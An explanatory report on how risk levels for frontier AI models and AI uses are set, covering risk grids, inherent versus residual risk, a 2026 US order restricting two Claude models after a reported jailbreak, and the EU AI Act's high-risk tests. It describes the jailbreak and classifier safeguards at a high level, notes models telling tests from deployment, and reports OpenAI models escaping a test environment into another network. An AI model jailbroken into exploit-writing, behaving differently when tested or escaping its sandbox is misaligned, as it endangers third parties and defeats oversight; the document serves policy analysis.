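# How the risk level of a frontier AI model or an AI use case is determined

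## What a risk level is and what an assessment needs

The risk level of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of a particular use of AI, is the category an assessment assigns it based on the harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. Governments and AI companies attach consequences to the level. A low level may mean no further paperwork, while a high one may bring compulsory tests, limits on access or a ban. The European Union's AI Act follows the principle that riskier applications face stricter rules, according to *Risk levels* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A risk tier is a level for which an authority or company has fixed its responses in advance, so that they apply to everything at that level. A threshold is the value or condition at which a model or use moves from one level to the next.

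Some schemes rate use cases, meaning uses of an AI system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Others rate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products.

Two invented examples illustrate the difference. In the first, an employer buys software that scores and ranks job applicants based on their applications, and a recruiter interviews the people near the top. The software has one narrow purpose, and the main worry is that it treats some applicants unfairly. In the second, a company has just finished training Model M, a general-purpose model with strong coding and biology skills. Nobody can list everything that people will do with Model M, and the worry is that a few will use it to break into computer networks or make a dangerous pathogen.

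### From hazard to level

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in defining a hazard as a source of potential harm. Examples are high voltage, a tendency in the ranking software to score women below men with the same record, and Model M's ability to find exploitable flaws in other people's software. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone, so an assessment also needs severity and likelihood. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, usually over a stated period. Risk is the combination of the two, as defined in the AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

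"Combined" leaves a good deal open. The simplest method is to multiply:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of AI risk, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. By that definition, a 1% chance of losing $100 million is the same risk as a certain loss of $1 million. When such numbers aren't available, assessors can describe likelihood and severity in words and look up the result in a grid. The table below shows three of the five levels of likelihood and severity from a grid for Australian government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. The grid belongs to an earlier version of the government's AI policy.

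| Likelihood | Insignificant harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium |

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* of severity descriptions helps an assessor place the ranking software on this grid. It describes moderate discrimination as doing noticeable harm to certain individuals or groups, and severe discrimination as pervasive and systemic, with severe harm across a broad part of the population. If the assessor thinks it possible that the software marks down older applicants at one mid-sized employer, the severity is moderate and the risk level is medium. If most large employers in the country bought the same, unchanged software, the flaw would shut older people out of much of the job market, so the severity would rise to severe and the risk level to high.

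The grid is easy to use, but it loses information. It rates both a rare catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance as medium, though their expected harms might differ a thousandfold. The boundaries between cells also can't be calculated, because setting them requires someone to decide how much risk other people should bear. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a society accepts an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. The paper observes that, in the absence of regulation, frontier AI companies have been deciding how much risk is acceptable.

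### Model, product and use

Suppose a software firm builds the applicant-ranking product on Model M. There are then three things to rate: the developer's model, the software firm's product and the employer's use of that product. Under the AI Act, the software firm is a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into an AI system, and the employer is a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. The product has an "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

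Another firm could build a grammar checker on the same model. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) gives grammar checks as an example of incidental use, which the Australian policy aims to leave out. The guidance lists recruitment among the areas that need careful attention, but adds that uses there are "not automatically high-risk". The same model can therefore have both a use that hardly anyone would assess and a use that can keep people from getting a job.

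The type of product doesn't determine the level either. The Bundesnetzagentur counts customer service chatbots among the applications that pose no particular risks. In the Australian state of New South Wales, a public-facing chatbot is automatically high-risk if it collects sensitive personal information or influences advice, as iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. These positions are compatible because the New South Wales rule depends on what the chatbot collects and what people do with its answers.

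Risk also depends on who uses the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the same capability that helps scientists develop new medicines might also help terrorists develop new toxins. This reasoning underlies the claim in *CENTRY* that risk is not an intrinsic property of a model and can change with the data, computing resources or deployment conditions.

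The best reason to rate models is that a few decisions about them affect every product built on them. Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk to public safety could stem from a small number of choices by frontier companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If Model M can give useful help with a pathogen, every product that contains it may have that ability too unless something blocks it, and an assessment of the ranking software probably wouldn't look for it. But a general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into one category. Ziosi and colleagues warn that classifying such a system may tie it too narrowly to a single field, and that companies may try to game the definitions to escape obligations. A model's risk level therefore always depends on assumptions about who will get access to the model and under what safeguards, and a good assessment states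 these assumptions. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and protection against theft.

### Four kinds of evidence

Assessors can base a risk level on what went into a model, what it can do in tests, what people intend to use it for, or an estimate of the harm itself.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual measure of inputs. A developer can forecast it before training begins, and because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, it helps regulators identify models to examine more closely. But it leaves out almost everything else, including what the finished model can do. Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

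Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a given field, come closer to measuring harm. An evaluator might ask Model M to find flaws in a piece of software or to correct a failed laboratory procedure. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary, even if no one has yet used that ability to do damage. These tests don't measure how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, or how well their targets defend themselves. The results can also be too low, because evaluators may allow a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat capability results as lower bounds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal for models whose trained parameters anyone can download, adds that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from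 real deployment, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Intended use identifies the setting and the people affected, which is enough to flag the applicant-ranking software before any testing. It doesn't cover what people do outside the stated purpose, a gap the AI Act partly fills with the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is nearly useless for Model M, because a general-purpose model is intended for nearly everything.

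An estimate of harm directly measures what matters, which is how likely the damage is and how large. It also allows comparison between fields, because deaths or dollars lost to a cyberattack and to a pathogen can be put on the same scale. Its weakness is reliability, because frontier AI has nothing like the record of past accidents that lets US aviation guidance set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Some harms may never be easy to express as a number. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and violations of human rights as examples, so the ranking software may be hard to rate numerically.

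For models, the closer the evidence is to the harm, the harder it is to get. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use estimates of harm to help set them.

### Before and after safeguards

An assessment also has to specify which situation it is rating. In a hypothetical calculation for Model M, assessors estimate the chance in any one year of a criminal attack that knocks out a regional hospital network and does $500 million of damage.

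| Situation | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only, no Model M | 2% | $10 million |
| Model M released without safeguards | 6% | $30 million |
| Model M released with safeguards | 3% | $15 million |

The risk before safeguards, which risk managers call inherent risk, is 6%. The residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards, is 3%. The marginal risk is the risk the model adds compared with a stated baseline. With safeguards on and existing tools as the baseline, it is one percentage point, or $5 million a year. A company could truthfully quote any of the three figures, and they give very different impressions of the same model.

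Official forms differ on this point too. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* now has Australian officials rate inherent risk, which it defines as the risk with the agency's standard controls in place but before any new ones. In a 2024 pilot, the agency's *3. Threshold assessment* had officials rate risk after taking planned controls into account. Under the pilot, a project could therefore have been rated lower than an otherwise identical one because its managers promised more controls.

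The residual figure holds only while the safeguards work. If somebody finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, the chance in the example rises from 3% back towards 6%. Caputo and colleagues therefore conclude that where attackers can remove or get around the safeguards, an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds.

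Marginal risk is harder to determine because it depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline. That baseline doesn't readily apply to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, since without the AI there is nothing to compare. According to Ziosi and colleagues, other baselines in use include human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If a rival has already released a model as capable and as well guarded as Model M, the chance of the hospital attack may already be 3% before Model M is released, which would make Model M's marginal risk about zero.

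There is a reasonable argument for counting only the risk that a release adds. Holding back a model protects nobody if the same help is cheap and available elsewhere, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that such a release adds minimal risk. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. But small increases can add up. If five releases in a row each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, that chance rises from 2% to 7%, yet no assessment reports an increase of more than one point. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a stronger form of the objection, that with existing models as the baseline, the overall risk from AI could grow exponentially. An assessment can guard against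 this by reporting the total risk alongside the increase.

### What "standardised" means

An assessment is standardised if everyone who applies it asks the same questions, runs the same tests, uses the same scale and follows the same rule for turning the answers into a level. Australia's current procedure for uses of AI is largely standardised. Officials rate eight fixed categories of risk, including discrimination, privacy and security, using written descriptions of each degree of severity. The Digital Transformation Agency requires them to choose the higher rating if they disagree or are unsure, and the highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating. If a government department bought the applicant-ranking software and rated it low in seven categories and high for discrimination, the overall rating would be high. Averaging the same eight ratings would give a much lower result,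 so the decision rule matters as much as the questions.

New South Wales has gone further and put its procedure into a spreadsheet that assigns the level of oversight automatically. The state's Office for AI told iTnews that the tool replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" and cuts the time from days to under 30 minutes. The time saved doesn't show whether two departments with the same project would get the same result, which depends on how much judgment the answers require. For example, two careful officials can still disagree about whether a harm is "possible" or "unlikely".

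The room for disagreement is much wider for Model M. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lets a company express its risk estimate in formats that include a word such as "moderate", a cell in a grid, or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Caputo and colleagues say that such differences in method make it hard to compare developers or to see the overall risk, which is the main argument for a common scale. One laboratory might give Model M a single attempt at each hacking task and compare the result with an internet search. Another might allow a hundred attempts with specialist tools and compare the result with last year's model. Both could report a "medium" risk, although their ratings would be based on very different tests and comparisons.

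## The June 2026 order against two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June. In effect, officials had put the models in a tier that foreign nationals could not use without a licence, but they never published the threshold for that tier.

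Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of the public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards, because in the worst case a jailbreak could give any member of the public the abilities of Mythos 5.

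### From a phone call to a shutdown

On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and nobody had objected.

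Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick gave no reason, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for American users as well.

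Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. In it, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, and they often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

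Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. "Unacceptable risk" is the closest thing to a criterion in the order, but it states a conclusion without specifying how likely the diversion must be, how much damage must follow or how anyone would measure either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and that the order covered foreigners of every nationality although the rule he cited concerns only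 a few countries.

It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends text and gets text back, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), found the legal basis plausible, partly because the export rules cover information needed to use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information. But Rozenshtein thought a ban on all foreign access would also require Fable 5's safeguards to be inadequate,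 a factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. She called the government's response "way out of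 line" with the report.

Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of what the demonstration added. It named the models it had compared, so others with access to the report could check the claim, and an outside expert who had read the report broadly agreed. But this evidence is about marginal risk, with other public models as the baseline, and an official could accept all of it and still worry about the inherent risk. If one bypass had worked, another might reach further, and the model behind Fable 5's safeguards had the abilities of Mythos 5. Caputo and colleagues' point about safeguards that attackers can get around supports that worry. A published criterion would have settled which of the two risks counted.

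The existence of a jailbreak can't be the whole criterion for restricting a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound. If every model can be jailbroken, the existence of a jailbreak doesn't explain why the government restricted only two.

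Officials, mostly speaking anonymously, gave reporters several other reasons. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

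These reasons require different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, answer the phone faster or check its Mythos customers more carefully. It couldn't harden the government's computers, and it could get below the Mythos threshold only by offering a weaker model.

### What changed before the withdrawal

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks between the company and the government before the decision. Fable 5, the version for the public, remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

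Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

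The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers one technique. Anthropic published it without the number of attempts or the prompts behind it. The risk also depends on how many times an attacker can try. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that the model's answers to successful attempts may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

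Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own body for testing AI models, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they tested both the old and new versions and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the order is harder to understand, since weak safeguards were supposedly the reason for it.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the letter gives Anthropic's commitments as the basis. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving the two models. The department had also re-evaluated the risk of diversion, and it reserved the right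 to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). None of this sets a pass mark, so another developer couldn't tell whether 99% was enough, whether 95% would have been, or whether the commitments mattered more than the classifier.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June. The US company makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. It said the shutdown had instantly deprived it of "the latest tool at the centre of its development", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Its complaint argued that the order went beyond what the export-control, emergency-powers and administrative-procedure laws allow, according to MLex's summary in *Anthropic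 customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The suit therefore did not settle whether the department had the power it used.

### A request instead of an order

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

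OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the most powerful version of the model didn't cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's own risk scale. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete, working one on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a gradual release. It also objected to making the arrangement permanent, because the arrangement keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

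Officials treated the two companies differently, though not necessarily unfairly. Anthropic received a binding order three days after its release, while OpenAI received a request before its own. Mythos 5 may have been uniquely risky, or officials may have learned from the first episode that delaying a model is easier than recalling one. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing the criterion officials used.

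### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials had good reasons to move fast if they believed what Amazon had told them. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a working jailbreak can spread online within hours. If the finding had been as serious as Sacks described, weeks of public comment would have left the model open to misuse by anyone who learned the method. By the government's account, officials issued the order only after they had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused. Sources close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused a fix and say it had received no details to act on.

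An export control was probably chosen for convenience. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. It calls the episode a contested safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument".

Security was a reason to hide the technique and the potential targets, but not the criterion for restricting a model. Publishing the Amazon report could have taught attackers the technique, and explaining which government systems needed hardening would have shown them where to aim. But attackers would gain nothing useful from knowing that the government will restrict a model if a bypass lets ordinary users carry out attacks that no other public model can help with. In an emergency, officials can suspend a model before explaining why, but they still owe the developer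 a reasoned decision the following week.

### What a public standard would have supplied

Suppose the developer of Model M finishes training it in late June 2026, finds it about as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, and wants to know whether it can release it. The public record shows that the government restricted two models after a jailbreak and that an anonymous official mentioned a "bar", but it doesn't show where the bar is. If the criterion were published, the developer could test Model M before launch and then build stronger safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. It could also warn customers such as Legion not to depend on a model that might become unavailable.

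A criterion needs a test that other people can repeat. Amazon, Anthropic and the administration drew opposite conclusions from what was apparently the same finding. If a published method specified the number of attempts, the tools and the comparison models, an independent laboratory could rerun the test and report whether Fable 5 passed. The exact prompts could stay confidential to make it harder for developers to train a model specifically to pass.

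The developer would also need a way to contest the result. Anthropic says that on the day of the order it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In a letter of 18 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Department whether the company had been given the factual basis for the concern and a chance to address it. They also asked what would get the order lifted and who would decide. A right of reply also helps the government, because a decision is more credible when an objection to it has been examined and rejected.

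The same four members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had evaluated all models against the same standard. The question was pointed because the administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. That doesn't show that the department acted out of hostility. The claim that only Mythos had crossed the bar would have been a good answer if results for rival models had been published so that outsiders could check it.

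A public standard can set the threshold in the wrong place or fall behind the technology, and developers may make their models as risky as it allows. Protecting the public also matters more than sparing a company an unpleasant surprise. But unpredictability also reduces safety, because a company that expects any reported jailbreak to get its product shut down has less reason to look for jailbreaks or share what it finds.

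In a letter of 3 August, more than seven weeks after the order, five Democratic senators were still asking how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability and from a capability that creates unacceptable risk (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked how officials would treat developers with comparable models consistently, and requested notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. But they also wrote that the government "cannot be passive", citing an incident in July in which OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review before release, but the senators wanted a framework in law.

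In an essay published days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, provided that it came with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department might not need a new law to publish a threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical characteristics that concern them, they could add a control to a holding category in the public export list, where every developer could read it.

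## The European test for high-risk uses

The European Union published its criteria in advance, unlike the US officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Its AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels, mostly by purpose, so a company that plans to sell applicant-ranking software can look up the level before writing any code. A separate part of the Act regulates general-purpose models such as Model M by capability, according to *AI Act* (2025), an overview by the European Parliament's research service.

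### The four levels and their dates

The Act bans the uses at the top level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next level down, but they have to manage the risks, meet standards for the data they use and provide for human oversight. The main duty at the third level is openness. For example, companies have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Nearly all other uses face no requirements under the Act.

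| Level | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibited, added in 2026 | "Nudification" apps | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, listed use | CV-sorting software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated product | AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Systems that converse with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other AI systems | No specific rules |

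*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. Lawmakers said they did so because technical standards and national authorities had been slow to arrive. They didn't postpone the duty to disclose AI interactions (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

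The high-risk rules will apply to software already on sale when they start only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that launches applicant-ranking software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Few companies leave their software unchanged for long, so how long a product stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

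### The product route

Article 6 of the Act determines whether a system is high-risk. The most detailed guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Act's deadline was 2 February, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission then extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. That text doesn't seem to have appeared by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) didn't list it among the latest developments. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

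Before applying Article 6, a company has to check that its product is an AI system. The Act's definition covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A spreadsheet that adds up points using a recruiter's fixed formula probably falls outside it. The company also has to check that the Act doesn't ban the system. For example, a tool that infers employees' emotions from their faces is illegal, whatever safeguards it has, unless it serves medical or safety purposes.

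Article 6 then sets out two routes to the high-risk level, and a system needs to meet the conditions of only one. The product route covers AI in goods regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as lifts, toys, medical devices and cars. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements.

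A component can be a safety component because of its function or the consequences of its failure. The European Commission gives the example of AI that controls when lift doors close. It qualifies because a malfunction could injure someone, even though its purpose may be to move people quickly. AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently qualifies if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that plans heating around a family's habits doesn't qualify, since a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

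In July the European Parliament and Council wrote a similar distinction into the Act. Features that serve only convenience or performance are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so the lift doors should still qualify. Lawmakers also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but machinery law will set the detailed requirements, which are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

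Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. According to the European Commission, choosing this option doesn't lower the risk level, because it only changes how the manufacturer proves that the product complies, not the product's risk class.

### The listed-use route

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a specific use on the list, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal act.

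For hiring, the Act lists the use of AI to recruit or select people, including by targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads this broadly, to cover software that "appreciably influences" the process, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it doesn't make the hiring decision.

Human involvement makes no difference at this step, because the software has the same purpose even if a recruiter reviews every result. The Act also requires human oversight of all high-risk systems, so it would make little sense to exempt a system for having it.

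### Exceptions, profiling and paperwork

A system on the list can still escape the high-risk level under Article 6(3) if its purpose is one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as auditing anonymised hiring records for bias, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
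- preparing for an assessment, such as indexing the files that somebody will later read

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions, but the European Commission interprets them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that scores or ranks its input, or labels documents "useful" or "less useful", does more than a procedural task. A system doesn't "improve" finished work if it arrives at a substantially different answer. A preparatory tool may give the decision-maker general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but it can't recommend what to do in a particular case. The exceptions apply only to listed uses, so the maker of the lift doors can't claim one.

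An AI system that profiles people can't use any of the four exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting how well they would do a job is. The rule also covers profiling of people other than job applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for recruiters who depart from company hiring patterns might otherwise qualify for an exception, but it can't use one because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

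The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exception the provider relies on and why there is no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union shortened the registration form in July but kept the duty to register, which they called crucial for effective supervision and public accountability.

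National authorities can ask for the written assessment at any time. If they disagree with it, they can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. The database also lets an employer look up the claimed exception before buying the system. These checks matter because a provider saves money by classifying its system as not high-risk, and nobody has to approve that classification in advance.

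### Three versions of the hiring software

The applicant-ranking software from the first example is high-risk. It is an AI system, the Act doesn't ban it, and it isn't part of a regulated product, but its purpose is to evaluate candidates, which is a listed use. None of the exceptions fits, because a ranking is a judgement about each applicant. Even if one did, the software would still be high-risk because it profiles people by using their personal data to predict how suitable they are. The European Commission reaches the same result for a nearly identical tool that produces lists such as "top 5 candidates", even though recruiters can override it.

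Now suppose the software only reformats CVs, putting each one into the same layout and filing its full contents in a searchable database. The Commission's draft exempts a very similar system. The software processes personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, so this isn't profiling. The provider documents and registers the exception, and the high-risk requirements don't apply.

The draft justifies this by describing organising CVs as a narrow procedural task, but it cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The mismatch doesn't change the result here, but a small change to the product could. If a recruiter searches the database for "project manager" and the software sorts the results by relevance, it is arguably ranking people. The example doesn't cover that case.

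The third version sorts CVs into piles and leaves every decision to a recruiter. Its risk level depends on how it sorts them. If it sorts by the vacancy each applicant chose, it should be exempt, like the Commission's example of a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. If it labels the piles "strong" and "weak", it is evaluating applicants and is high-risk, even if the recruiter reads every CV. The Commission says a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The human's role can only help to show that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory.

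Several other examples in the draft come in near-identical pairs:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Writes a job description and chooses the required qualifications | Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter supplies |
| Suggests vacancies to jobseekers on behalf of an employment agency | Suggests vacancies to a candidate who runs the tool privately |
| Turns a background check into a risk score | Confirms that an applicant's accreditation is genuine |
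| Targets adverts for a vacancy by age and background | Advertises the company as a good place to work, with no vacancy attached |

Most of these distinctions are sensible. Whoever chooses the qualifications for a job largely determines who can get it. The distinction between the two vacancy tools is harder to defend on grounds of risk, because both could steer women towards lower-paid work. The Commission treats them differently because the candidate controls the private tool and uses it outside the employer's recruitment process.

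### General-purpose systems and agents

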